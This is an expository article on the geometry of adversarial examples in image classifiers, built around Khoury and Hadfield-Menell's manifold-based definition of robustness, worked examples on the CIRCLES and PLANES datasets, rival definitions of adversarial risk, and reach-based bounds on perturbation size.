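# Adversarial examples as errors in a tubular neighbourhood of the data manifold

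## Background: data manifolds, perturbations and two small examples

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but that a machine-learning classifier puts in the wrong class. In the standard case, someone changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a neural network that had recognised the object now mislabels it. Such errors matter most where somebody has a reason to provoke them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, listed vision for autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection as examples.

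*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) starts from the whole set of inputs from which a class's data come, rather than from a single input and its surroundings, as many accounts do. An adversarial example is then, roughly, a misclassified point within a chosen distance ε of that set, and a robust classifier must be right on the entire region within that distance. This section introduces the terms needed from machine learning and geometry, along with two examples from the paper that are small enough to check by hand.

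### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input one label from a finite set. An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x_1, …, x_d), which we can treat as a point in d-dimensional space. For example, a greyscale image from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 28 by 28 pixels, so its brightness values form a point in 784-dimensional space, and the classifier labels it as one of ten digits. The classifier also labels every other point in that space, though the great majority don't look like digits. It therefore divides the space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet.

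A learning algorithm finds f by adjusting many parameters until f gives the right labels on a training sample, a finite set X = {X_1, …, X_n} of inputs with known labels. The usual check is the accuracy of f on a second sample from the same source. Both samples are finite and contain only ordinary inputs, so high accuracy on them does not determine where the decision boundary runs in the rest of the space.

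Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the decision boundary can run extremely close to ordinary inputs, and they coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered slightly to cross it. They took an image x, picked a wrong label for it, and searched for the smallest change η such that f(x + η) equals that label while every pixel stays within its permitted range. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it. The search still succeeded for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the period, labelled altered photographs of quite different things "ostrich". Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different images, so the errors were not specific to a single training run.

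In the MNIST experiments, one small network with two hidden layers of 100 units each misclassified 1.64% of ordinary test images. Carefully chosen perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images. These are toy networks from 2013, so we can infer little about current systems from their error rates. But any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for the contrast between random and carefully chosen directions.

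### Measuring a perturbation

"Slightly" needs a number. A norm assigns a length to a vector, and most work on adversarial examples uses one of two. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm, or maximum norm, is the largest absolute value among the entries. For the vector η = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) they come to

‖η‖₂ = √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3

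‖η‖∞ = max(0.1, 0.2, 0.2) = 0.2

The distance between two points is the norm of their difference, and the ball of radius ε around x contains all points within distance ε of x. In the plane, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with side 2ε. In three dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a solid sphere and the ℓ∞ ball is a cube.

The two norms are close for a vector with three entries, but they need not be for one with 784. If every pixel of an MNIST image shifts by 0.1, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 but an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white has norm 1 in both. The faint overall change is therefore larger than the single-pixel change in ℓ2 norm but smaller in ℓ∞ norm. Szegedy and colleagues reported per-pixel sizes, which are ℓ2 norms divided by √784 = 28, so their adversarial perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6 and the stronger random noise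 has one of about 8.4.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for using the maximum norm. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should therefore not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that. For MNIST, the paper allows much larger changes of 0.25 per pixel, because the images are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after such a change. In both cases, the norm is a proxy for similarity as a person would judge it.

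Balls of this kind are also the basis of a common defence. In adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, the learning algorithm searches the ball around each training point for the perturbation that does the most damage, and then adjusts the classifier's parameters to do better at that perturbed point. If L is the loss, a number that is high when the classifier's output fits the correct label y badly, the algorithm looks for parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training points (x, y), of

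max L(θ, x + η, y), the maximum running over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

### Manifolds, dimension and codimension

Near any of its points, a manifold looks like a piece of flat space of some fixed dimension k. A curve is a manifold of dimension 1, and a surface is a manifold of dimension 2. The surface of a globe has dimension 2, although it sits in three-dimensional space, because latitude and longitude are enough to locate any point on it. A manifold may have edges, as a sheet of paper does.

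A circle of radius 1 in the plane consists of the points (cos t, sin t). Each point is specified by the single number t, so k = 1. The codimension of a manifold is the dimension d of the surrounding space minus k, here 2 − 1 = 1. It is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. Each point of the circle has one such direction, along the radius, which can be followed inwards or outwards.

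Now put the same circle in 500 dimensions by writing 498 zeros after the first two coordinates:

(cos t, sin t, 0, …, 0).

The circle still has dimension 1 and the same length, but its codimension is now 499, because one can leave it along the radius or along any of the 498 added axes. A step of 0.5 from the point (1, 0, 0, …, 0) along any added axis ends exactly 0.5 away from the circle. Along the third axis, for example, it ends at (1, 0, 0.5, 0, …, 0). A step in a random direction goes almost entirely off the circle. On average, only 1/d of its squared length lies along the circle, where d is the dimension of the surrounding space. This fraction is half in the plane and 0.2% in 500 dimensions. Codimension therefore depends on both the set and the space around it, and adding dimensions to the space raises it without changing the set.

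The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that data with very many coordinates lie on, or close to, a manifold of much lower dimension. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) quotes Cayton's 2005 statement that "the dimensionality of many data sets is only artificially high", meaning that a data point may have thousands of features and yet depend on a few underlying parameters. For example, suppose a fixed camera photographs a cup on a turntable under fixed lighting. Each photograph has many thousands of pixel values, but the angle of the turntable determines all of them, so the photographs trace out a closed curve in the space of images as the cup goes round once. If the lamp can move as well, the dimension goes up by one or two. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives speech sounds and images of solid objects under different lighting and camera positions as examples,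 and attributes the low dimension to constraints from physical laws.

Pixel values chosen at random give a picture of noise, which suggests that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of all images. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) uses the example of faces. Under the manifold hypothesis, the set of all face images is a thin subset of the space of all images, with far fewer dimensions.

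These statements differ slightly. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* places the data near a manifold, whereas Cayton assumes they are drawn from the manifold itself, and the 2022 paper notes that people use the name loosely for a family of related assumptions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adopt the strict version and extend it to classes. Inputs of class i come from a class manifold M_i, the data manifold M is the union of all the M_i, and the training sample X is a finite set of points on M. They assume this in their mathematics, but whether photographs or scanned digits fit the assumption is an empirical question.

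### CIRCLES and PLANES

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell constructed two artificial data sets in which the assumption holds by design. Formulas define the class manifolds and every distance between them, so the correct label is known whenever a classifier makes a mistake. Each data set has two classes, and the dimension d of the surrounding space can be chosen.

CIRCLES consists of two concentric circles in the plane of the first two coordinates, with all other coordinates zero. The first class lies on the circle of radius 1 and the second on the circle of radius 3. Both class manifolds have dimension 1, so the codimension is d − 1. Every point on either circle is at an ℓ2 distance of 2 from the other circle. For example, the closest point to (1, 0) on the outer circle is (3, 0). One decision boundary that separates the classes is the set where x_1² + x_2² = 4. In the plane this is a circle of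 radius 2, and in three dimensions it is a cylinder that extends infinitely above and below the data.

No flat boundary can separate these classes, whatever the value of d. The average of a linear function over a circle equals the function's value at the centre. The two circles share a centre, so the function has the same average on both and cannot be positive on all of one and negative on all of the other. The classifier's boundary therefore has to bend around the inner circle.

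The training and test samples for CIRCLES each have 1,000 random points per circle. Neighbouring training points are on average 0.006 apart on the inner circle and 0.019 apart on the outer one. Some gaps are wider because the points are random, but the widest on the outer circle should be only about 0.14, which is small compared with the distance of 2 between the classes.

PLANES has no curvature. Its class manifolds are two square sheets, parallel and directly opposite each other:

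first class: (x_1, x_2, 0, …, 0, 0)

second class: (x_1, x_2, 0, …, 0, 2)

with x_1 and x_2 both running from −10 to 10. Each sheet has side 20 and dimension 2, the codimension is d − 2, and the smallest possible case is d = 3. The ℓ2 distance from any point of one sheet to the other sheet is again 2. A flat boundary is enough this time, for instance the set where x_d = 1.

Here the training points sit on a regular grid instead of falling at random. The sparsest version has 450 of them, 15 by 15 on each sheet, at a spacing of √2 ≈ 1.41. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell put the test points at the centres of the grid squares, each at distance exactly 1 from the four corners of its square. No point on either sheet is farther than that from a training point. They also made denser grids, with 1,682 and 6,498 points, which reduce the distance from centre to corner to 1/2 and 1/4.

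Raising d in either data set only adds coordinates that are zero for every data point. This increases the codimension of the manifolds but doesn't change their dimension or shape, the distances between data points, or the density of the training sample on the manifolds.

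## The definition, its rivals, and whether nearby points keep their label

Fix a norm and a distance ε. The ε-neighbourhood M_i^ε of a class manifold M_i contains every point of the input space within distance ε of M_i, and M^ε is the union of these sets over all classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define an ε-adversarial example for a classifier f as a point x with

x ∈ M_i^ε and f(x) ≠ i.

The classifier is robust at distance ε if no such point exists, that is, if it returns label i everywhere in M_i^ε for every class i.

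For CIRCLES in three dimensions with ε = 0.5, the neighbourhood of the inner circle is a solid tube of radius 0.5 centred on the circle. The point (1.2, 0, 0.3) is inside the tube, because its distance to the nearest point of the circle, (1, 0, 0), is √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36, so any label other than the first class is an error there. The point (1.2, 0, 0.5) is about 0.54 from the circle, which puts it outside the tube. It is also far from the outer circle, so the classifier may label it either way.

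The adversary in this definition may start from any point of M, including points outside the test sample, points the data source rarely produces, and points the classifier already gets wrong. Since M is part of M^ε, an ordinary mistake on an unperturbed input counts as an adversarial example at distance zero, and a classifier that makes even one is not robust for any ε. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore treat robustness as a problem of generalisation, in which the data come from a set of dimension k but the classifier has to be right on a set of the full dimension d.

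If ε is so large that the neighbourhoods of two classes overlap, no classifier can be robust, because a point in the overlap would need two labels.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call M^ε a tubular neighbourhood. In topology, the term also requires every point of the neighbourhood to have a single nearest point on the manifold. M^ε contains all points within ε of the manifold, so it need not meet this requirement. With ε = 1, the neighbourhood of the inner circle in the plane is a full disc of radius 2, which includes the circle's centre. The centre is equally far from every point of the circle, but the definition still works there because all those nearest points belong to the same class.

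### Other definitions

The rival definitions concern an input x, drawn at random from the data, and a perturbed version x′ within distance ε of it. Write c for the true labelling, which for images usually means a person's judgement. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what they compare with the classifier's answer f(x′):

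- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier changes its mind.
- Original label: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier fails to give the true label of the input before the perturbation.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the perturbed input itself.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a stricter definition. They count a change from x to x′ as adversarial only if the classifier is right about x, the true label is the same at both points, and the classifier is wrong about x′. This excludes perturbations that change the true label and inputs that the classifier already got wrong.

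An image can be an adversarial example under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose x is a handwritten 3. The table lists four possible cases and whether x′ counts as an adversarial example in each.

| What x′ shows | Answers on x, then x′ | Prediction change | Original label | Error region | Suggala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 3 | 3, then 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
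| a 5 | 3, then 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| a 5 | 3, then 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| a 3 | 5, then 5 | no | yes | yes | no |

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and classifiers with too little sensitivity still labelled it a 3.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's definition is a form of the original-label definition. An adversary can reach each point of M_i^ε from some input with label i, and the classifier must answer i there. The starting point can be anywhere on M instead of being drawn at random. If an adversary turns a 3 into a 5 and the new image is within ε of both the manifold of threes and the manifold of fives, both answers are errors. If the image is within ε of the manifold of threes only, the correct answer is 3 by definition, even if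 a person sees a 5.

According to Diochnos and colleagues, the three definitions in their list coincide when the classifier is right about every unperturbed input and the true label never changes within distance ε. They also give an example where the definitions diverge. The inputs are random strings of bits, and a rule outputs yes when all the bits on its list are 1. Suppose the true rule lists 2 bits, while the learned rule lists those 2 and 18 irrelevant ones. To change the learned rule's output, an adversary usually has to switch on every listed bit that is 0, and their formula gives an average of 10 flips. To make the learned rule wrong, the adversary can switch on just the 2 bits that matter, which takes about 1 flip on average. The right answer is then yes, and the learned rule almost certainly still outputs no. The learned rule therefore looks about ten times as robust under the prediction-change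 definition as under the error-region definition.

Under the original-label definition, a classifier that is always correct can still have adversarial examples. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with parity, where the true label is whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so a classifier that always gives the true label has an adversarial example one flip away from every input. It has none under the error-region definition, which Gourdeau and colleagues prefer for this reason.

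A difficulty with that definition is that it depends on the true labels of points where there are no data. Gourdeau and colleagues consider data in which the first two bits are always equal, so the true label could be either the first bit or the second. Both rules fit every sample, but they disagree once an adversary flips one of the two bits. Any classifier has an error-region risk of at least 1/2 under one of the two rules, and more data of the same kind will not help. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell avoid this problem by stipulating that every point in the neighbourhood of a class manifold has that class's label, which is unambiguous as long as the neighbourhoods of different classes do not overlap.

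The original-label definition is also easier to apply, because checking an answer at x′ requires only the known label of x. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the error-region definition as much less studied. Recent theoretical work such as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) still uses the original label, counting an error whenever a perturbation can move a point into the opposite class.

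The choice of definition also affects a well-known claim that accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose two inputs with different true labels lie within ε of each other. An accurate classifier has to switch its answer between them, and the original-label definition then counts it as fragile at both. Suggala and colleagues regard much of the reported conflict as an artefact of that definition. Their own definition counts an adversarial error only if the true label stays the same, and they took the true labels from a Bayes optimal classifier, which picks the most likely label at every input. They showed that, among all possible classifiers, those that minimise a combination of ordinary and adversarial error are also Bayes optimal, so robustness does not require giving up accuracy. To get the same result without the requirement that the label stay the same, they had to assume that there is zero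 probability of drawing an input that has a differently labelled point within ε.

### Three ways to measure failure

Three measures of a classifier's failure on M^ε can give very different results. The first is whether M^ε contains any error, which decides robustness in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's sense. The second is the vulnerable share, the proportion of M that has an error within distance ε. Most experiments estimate robust accuracy, which is one minus the vulnerable share. The third is the volume share, the proportion of the volume of M^ε that the classifier gets wrong.

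To see how much they can differ, consider one flat sheet like those of PLANES in 502 dimensions, with codimension 500, and let ε = 1. Suppose the classifier's boundary is flat and parallel to the sheet at distance 0.5, and that every label beyond it is wrong. From any point of the sheet, a step of slightly more than 0.5 straight towards the boundary leads to an error, so the vulnerable share is 100% and robust accuracy is zero.

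The volume share is minute. At a point of the sheet, the perpendicular directions form a 500-dimensional space, and the neighbourhood's cross-section in that space is a ball of radius 1. The classifier is wrong on a cap of this ball, the part where the height z towards the boundary exceeds 0.5. Let v be a point of the cap, and let a be the point at height 0.5 directly above the ball's centre. Then

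‖v − a‖² = ‖v‖² − z + 0.25 ≤ 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

The cap therefore fits inside a ball of radius √0.75. Volume in 500 dimensions grows with the 500th power of the radius, so the cap fills less than

(√0.75)^500 = 0.75^250 ≈ 6 × 10⁻³²

of the cross-section. The neighbourhood also extends a little past the edges of the sheet. The cross-sections there are smaller balls, and the fraction beyond the boundary is smaller still, so the bound holds for the whole neighbourhood.

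Testing a billion random points of this neighbourhood every second since the beginning of the universe would almost certainly not have revealed an error, but an adversary who knows the direction finds one from any starting point. This is an extreme form of the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues saw between random noise and carefully chosen perturbations.

The measures can also differ when errors are rare. Suppose the classifier is right everywhere except at a single point, 0.6 above the middle of the sheet. The starting points within distance 1 of that point form a disc of radius √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, which covers an area of about 2 out of the sheet's 400. This classifier isn't robust by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's definition, but its robust accuracy is 99.5% and the volume share of its errors is zero.

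The appropriate measure depends on the threat. If the adversary can choose the input as well as the perturbation, a single error is enough for an attack to succeed. If someone else supplies the input, the adversary's chance of success is the vulnerable share. The volume share applies to random perturbations.

### Escape energy

All three measures refer to a single value of ε. A preprint by Huang (2026), *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, instead assigns each point x of M an escape energy φ(x), the smallest perturbation budget that takes x to the decision boundary along a path available to the adversary. If the adversary can move x in any direction and a norm measures the budget, φ(x) is the distance from x to the boundary.

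The escape set X_δ contains the points of M with φ(x) ≤ δ, and Huang calls its probability under the data distribution the vulnerable mass at δ. When the classifier is right on all of M, this mass equals the vulnerable share at ε = δ, except for borderline cases where the budget only just reaches the boundary. Increasing δ from zero then gives a curve of robust accuracy, of which the accuracy usually reported at one radius is a single point.

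For the sheet with the parallel boundary, φ equals 0.5 everywhere, and the vulnerable mass jumps from 0 to 100% at δ = 0.5. If the boundary is tilted so that its height above the sheet rises evenly from 0.2 at one edge to 1.2 at the opposite edge, the vulnerable mass is about 20% at δ = 0.4 and about 30% at δ = 0.5. An evaluation at ε = 0.4 would rank the parallel boundary higher, with robust accuracy of 100% against about 80%, but one at ε = 0.5 would rank the tilted boundary higher, with about 70% against 0%. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's definition uses only the lowest escape energy, which is 0.5 for the parallel boundary and about 0.2 for the tilted one.

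Huang also derives a law for how fast the vulnerable mass grows. On a part of M where the geometry is regular enough, raising the budget from δ to a slightly larger δ + t adds an amount proportional to t^γ, where

γ = (m − d_λ)/β_λ.

Here m is the dimension of M (written k elsewhere), d_λ is the number of independent directions along M in which φ is constant to first order, and β_λ is the exponent with which φ grows in the remaining directions. For the tilted boundary, m = 2, d_λ = 1 and β_λ = 1, so γ = 1 and each extra 0.01 of budget exposes about another 1% of the sheet. The law requires strong regularity assumptions, and Huang presents the theory as a structural description, not an algorithm.

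Escape energy does not determine the volume share. With the parallel boundary, φ is 0.5 everywhere in any codimension. In codimension 1, the cross-section is a line segment from −1 to 1 and the classifier is wrong above 0.5, so the volume share is a quarter. In codimension 500, the volume share is below 6 × 10⁻³².

### Do points near a class deserve its label?

The definition assigns label i to every point within ε of M_i. The mathematical model provides labels only on M, so the labels off M are stipulated. Tramèr and colleagues point out that people can often name the digit in an image that no data source would ever produce. For images, we can therefore compare the stipulated labels with human ones.

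Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked a nearest neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the closest training image. Their attack repeatedly moves an MNIST digit away from nearby training images of its own class and towards those of other classes, and some of the results begin to look like the other digit. They judge that most people would read one altered 0 as an 8, but a network from Mądry and colleagues, adversarially trained for robustness, still labelled it 0 with a confidence of 0.91. They consider this arguably as much of an error as a label wrongly changed by an attack. That view is hard to reconcile with their own definition, under which 0 is the correct answer if the altered image lies within the chosen ε of the zeros. The evidence that the definition can conflict with human judgement is slight, since they show only four digits and did not ask other people to label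 them.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether nearby images keep their label. They distinguished sensitivity attacks, which change the classifier's answer but not the true label, from invariance attacks, which do the reverse. To build an invariance attack, their program took an MNIST digit and searched the images of other classes for the closest one, allowing small shifts and rotations that leave the label intact. It then moved the digit towards that image within a fixed limit. They also made some of the altered images by hand. Several people labelled each result, and an attack succeeded if more than 70% of them agreed on a digit different from the original.

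| Limit on the change | How made | Share of images whose human label changed |
|---|---|---|
| no change | – | 0% |
| few pixels changed | program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | by hand | 88% |

The programmed attacks used 100 test digits for each kind of limit. These rates are best read as lower bounds, because a failed attempt doesn't show that no label-changing perturbation exists. They also don't show that most images near a digit have a different label. As with the flat sheet, the label-changing images could fill a negligible share of the volume. But the definition covers every point of the neighbourhood, so the existence of such images is enough to count against it.

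Mądry and colleagues trained their robust MNIST network for a limit of 0.3, and Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, so 0.3 is not unusually large. People can probably still read the digits after most changes of this size, but not after changes designed to alter the digit.

The consequences are clearest for a network proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of MNIST test images under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On images altered within that limit, Tramèr and colleagues found that the network agreed with the human labels in 60% of cases for the programmed attack and 12% for the handmade one. The proof is sound, but the property it guarantees causes the failure, because the network keeps the original label even when people no longer give it, as happened for 88% of the handmade images. The network is therefore highly robust by the original-label definition but does no better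 than chance on the handmade images by the error-region definition. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported that MNIST networks with ordinary adversarial robustness are more vulnerable to invariance attacks.

For colour photographs, the evidence consists of examples rather than counts. Suggala and colleagues reproduce altered images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, in which they judge that a bounded perturbation has changed the true label, but they give no human label counts. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and compared this change with meaningless random noise of the same size. They argued in 2020 that the problem had not yet appeared in experiments on photographs because nobody could train networks to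 withstand considerable perturbations of them. The pineapple shows that the ℓ2 ball of radius 19 around that photograph contains images with different labels, but not whether much smaller balls do.

### Choosing a smaller ε

One reply is that these experiments used too large an ε. For an input x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true label. If ε is below ε*(x) for every x in M, then every point of M^ε with a recognisable label has the right one, and the premise holds. The limit of 1/255 per pixel that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from 8-bit images is one such choice of ε.

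The reply is sound, but it narrows what robustness covers. The most easily altered input in M limits the perturbation size for all the others, and many harmless changes are larger than the smallest harmful one. Changing the 20 pixels that turned a 3 into a 5 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most √20 ≈ 4.5, if each pixel changes by no more than the full brightness range of 1. Lightening the black background of the same 3 by 0.2 leaves the image plainly a 3, but if the background takes up 600 of the 784 pixels, the ℓ2 norm of this change is 0.2 × √600 ≈ 4.9. Any ℓ2 ball around the 3 that is small enough to exclude the 5 therefore also excludes the image with the lighter background, and the classifier may get that image wrong without violating the definition.

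Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Suppose some image of another class is closer to x than some image of x's own class. If ε is smaller than the distance to the other-class image, robustness places no constraint on the same-class image, and the classifier may still misclassify it. If ε reaches the other-class image, a classifier that is robust around x must mislabel that image. They also found that a modest ε does not fully avoid this second problem, since even MNIST networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 per pixel were more vulnerable to their invariance attacks than undefended networks.

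A better measure of distance would remove the dilemma if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the original classification task. With it and one labelled example of each class, we could classify any image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

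## How large the neighbourhood can be: reach and the distance between classes

People's judgement of labels and the distance between the classes both limit ε, the latter because no classifier can be robust once the neighbourhoods of two classes overlap. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use a set they call the decision axis to find the ε at which the overlap begins. The decision axis closely resembles an older object, the medial axis, and the literature uses "reach" for the distance to either one.

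### Two axes and two reaches

The decision axis Λ is the set of points in the input space whose nearest points on M lie on two or more class manifolds. Most points are closest to a single class manifold. For CIRCLES in the plane, Λ is the circle of radius 2. For CIRCLES in higher dimensions, it is the cylinder x_1² + x_2² = 4, and for PLANES it is the hyperplane x_d = 1.

The medial axis is the closure of the set of points that have two or more nearest points on M, whether or not those nearest points belong to different classes. It therefore contains Λ and often other points too. For CIRCLES in the plane, it also contains the centre, which is equally far from every point of the inner circle. In three dimensions, it contains the vertical line through the centre.

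The closure adds a set's limit points, which matters when M has a sharp corner. Consider a V-shaped curve. Every point inside the V on the line that bisects its angle has a nearest point on each arm, however close it is to the tip. The tip's only nearest point is itself, so it belongs to the medial axis only because of the closure. *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning* (2022) leaves out the closure and notes that the medial axis may then have no point at the minimum distance from M.

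Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the reach relative to any set T, as the smallest distance between a point of M and a point of T. If T is the decision axis, this is R. If T is the decision boundary of a classifier that is right on M, it is the minimum length of a perturbation that causes an error. Federer introduced the term in 1959 with T fixed as the medial axis, and later mathematicians have mostly followed him, as in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017). The statement "ε must be smaller than the reach" can therefore refer to either R or the Federer reach. Both depend on the norm, which is ℓ2 below unless stated otherwise.

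### Why R is half the distance between the classes

Suppose that every class manifold is compact (closed and bounded) and that no two of them intersect. Then some pair of points p and q from different classes is closest together. Let D be the distance between them. We claim that R = D/2.

The midpoint m of p and q is at distance D/2 from both. No point x of M is closer to m than that, because x would then satisfy

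‖x − p‖ ≤ ‖x − m‖ + ‖m − p‖ < D/2 + D/2 = D,

and likewise ‖x − q‖ < D. But x belongs to a different class from at least one of p and q, and points of different classes are never closer than D. So p and q are both nearest points of m, which puts m on the decision axis at distance D/2 from M. This proves that R is at most D/2.

For the converse, let y be any point of Λ and let r be its distance from M. By definition, y has nearest points a and b on different classes, both at distance r. Then

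D ≤ ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a − y‖ + ‖y − b‖ = 2r,

so r is at least D/2. No point of the decision axis is closer to M than D/2, and therefore R = D/2. The proof uses only the triangle inequality and works in every norm.

R also does not depend on the shape of the classes. A class manifold may bend sharply, fold back on itself or have corners without changing R, as long as its smallest distance to another class stays the same.

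The Federer reach does depend on shape. *Fitting a manifold to data in the presence of large noise* (2023) restates a formula of Federer's that avoids the medial axis altogether. For a manifold without edges, take two distinct points p and q, and let h be the distance from q to the tangent line or tangent plane at p. The Federer reach is the smallest value of

‖q − p‖² / (2h)

over all such pairs. (If there is no smallest value, it is the limit from above.)

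For two concentric circles in the plane with radii 0.2 and 3, the Federer reach is 0.2, the distance from the inner circle to its centre, while R is 1.4, half the distance between the circles. Two points of the inner circle separated by an angle θ are 0.4 sin(θ/2) apart, and each lies h = 0.4 sin²(θ/2) from the tangent at the other, so the formula gives 0.2 for every such pair. For the points (0.2, 0) and (3, 0), on different circles, ‖q − p‖ and h are both 2.8, and the formula gives 1.4.

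In general, the Federer reach of M is the smaller of R and the smallest Federer reach of any single class. A point with nearest points on two different classes is at least R away from M. A point with two nearest points on the same class is at least that class's reach away from M. Conversely, if a point on one class's medial axis is less than R from that class, it is farther from every other class, so it is also on the medial axis of M.

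| Classes | Smallest distance between them | R | Federer reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCLES, radii 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PLANES | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Circles of radius 0.2 and 3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

A flat square sheet is convex, and convex sets have infinite Federer reach, so in PLANES only the gap between the sheets limits the neighbourhood's size. In CIRCLES, the inner circle's radius happens to equal half the gap. The two reaches therefore coincide in both of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's data sets, so experiments on them can't show which of the two matters.

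### When a robust classifier exists

If ε < R, giving every point the label of the nearest class manifold correctly classifies all points within ε of the class manifolds. If x is within ε of M_i, every other class manifold is at least 2R − ε from x, because the manifolds are at least 2R apart. Since ε < R, 2R − ε is greater than ε, so M_i is the nearest class manifold and x gets the label i. For CIRCLES with ε = 0.9, every point in the neighbourhood of the inner circle is at most 0.9 from that circle and at least 1.1 from the outer one.

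Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reach the same conclusion through the decision axis Λ. Their Lemma 8 states that every continuous path from one class manifold to another crosses Λ. The distance to the first class minus the distance to the second is negative at the start of the path and positive at the end, so it must be zero somewhere in between. With two classes, that point lies on Λ. Their Corollary 10 adds that Λ does not touch M^ε when ε < R, so the decision axis then separates the classes without passing through the neighbourhood of either.

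When ε ≥ R, the midpoint of the closest pair is within ε of two classes, so any label it gets is wrong for one of them. A robust classifier therefore exists exactly when ε < R. With circles of radius 0.2 and 3, this allows ε = 1.3, more than six times the Federer reach. The neighbourhood of the inner circle is then a disc of radius 1.5, that of the outer circle is a ring with inner radius 1.7, and a boundary at radius 1.6 separates them.

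The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but that classifier measures distances to M itself, whereas a learning algorithm has only a finite sample of M. The condition also guarantees only that the stipulated labels don't contradict one another, so people could still disagree with them, as they did with many of the altered digits in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments.

### How much is lost above R

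Some classifiers remain useful when ε exceeds R, because R depends only on the closest pair of points from different classes. Suppose one class is the line segment from (0, 0) to (10, 0), and the other is the segment from (0, 0.2) to (10, 2.2). They are 0.2 apart at one end and more than 2 apart at the other, so R = 0.1. Now let ε = 0.5, and let the classifier assign everything within 0.5 of the first segment to the first class and everything else to the second. Every point on the first segment is safe. A point on the second segment is vulnerable if it lies within 1 of the first segment, and 40% of them do. If the classes are equally common, the robust accuracy is 80%, although ε is five times R.

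A large ε does more harm on CIRCLES, because every point is equally far from the other class. Two points at the same angle on the inner and outer circles have a midpoint at radius 2, which is within ε of both when ε ≥ 1. Any label for the midpoint is wrong for one of them, so a classifier can be robust at no more than one point of each pair. If the classes are equally common and spread evenly around the circles, no classifier can have robust accuracy above 50% when ε ≥ 1, and giving every input the same label already achieves 50%.

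Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 9 measures the loss by volume. For two classes and points drawn uniformly from M^ε, the best possible accuracy is

1 − ½ · vol(M_1^ε ∩ M_2^ε) / vol(M_1^ε ∪ M_2^ε).

A classifier can always be right except in the overlap, where any answer is wrong half the time under the proof's assumption that both labels are equally likely.

For CIRCLES in the plane with ε = 1.5, the neighbourhood of the inner circle is the disc of radius 2.5, and the neighbourhood of the outer circle is the ring between radii 1.5 and 4.5. They overlap in the ring between 1.5 and 2.5, which has area (6.25 − 2.25)π = 4π. Together they fill the disc of radius 4.5, with area 20.25π. The best accuracy is

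1 − ½ · 4/20.25 ≈ 0.90.

Because of the factor of ½, this figure is lower than the share of the neighbourhood that meets the definition of an adversarial example. Every point in the overlap is an error with respect to one of the classes, whichever label it receives, so adversarial examples fill at least 4/20.25 of the neighbourhood, or about 20%.

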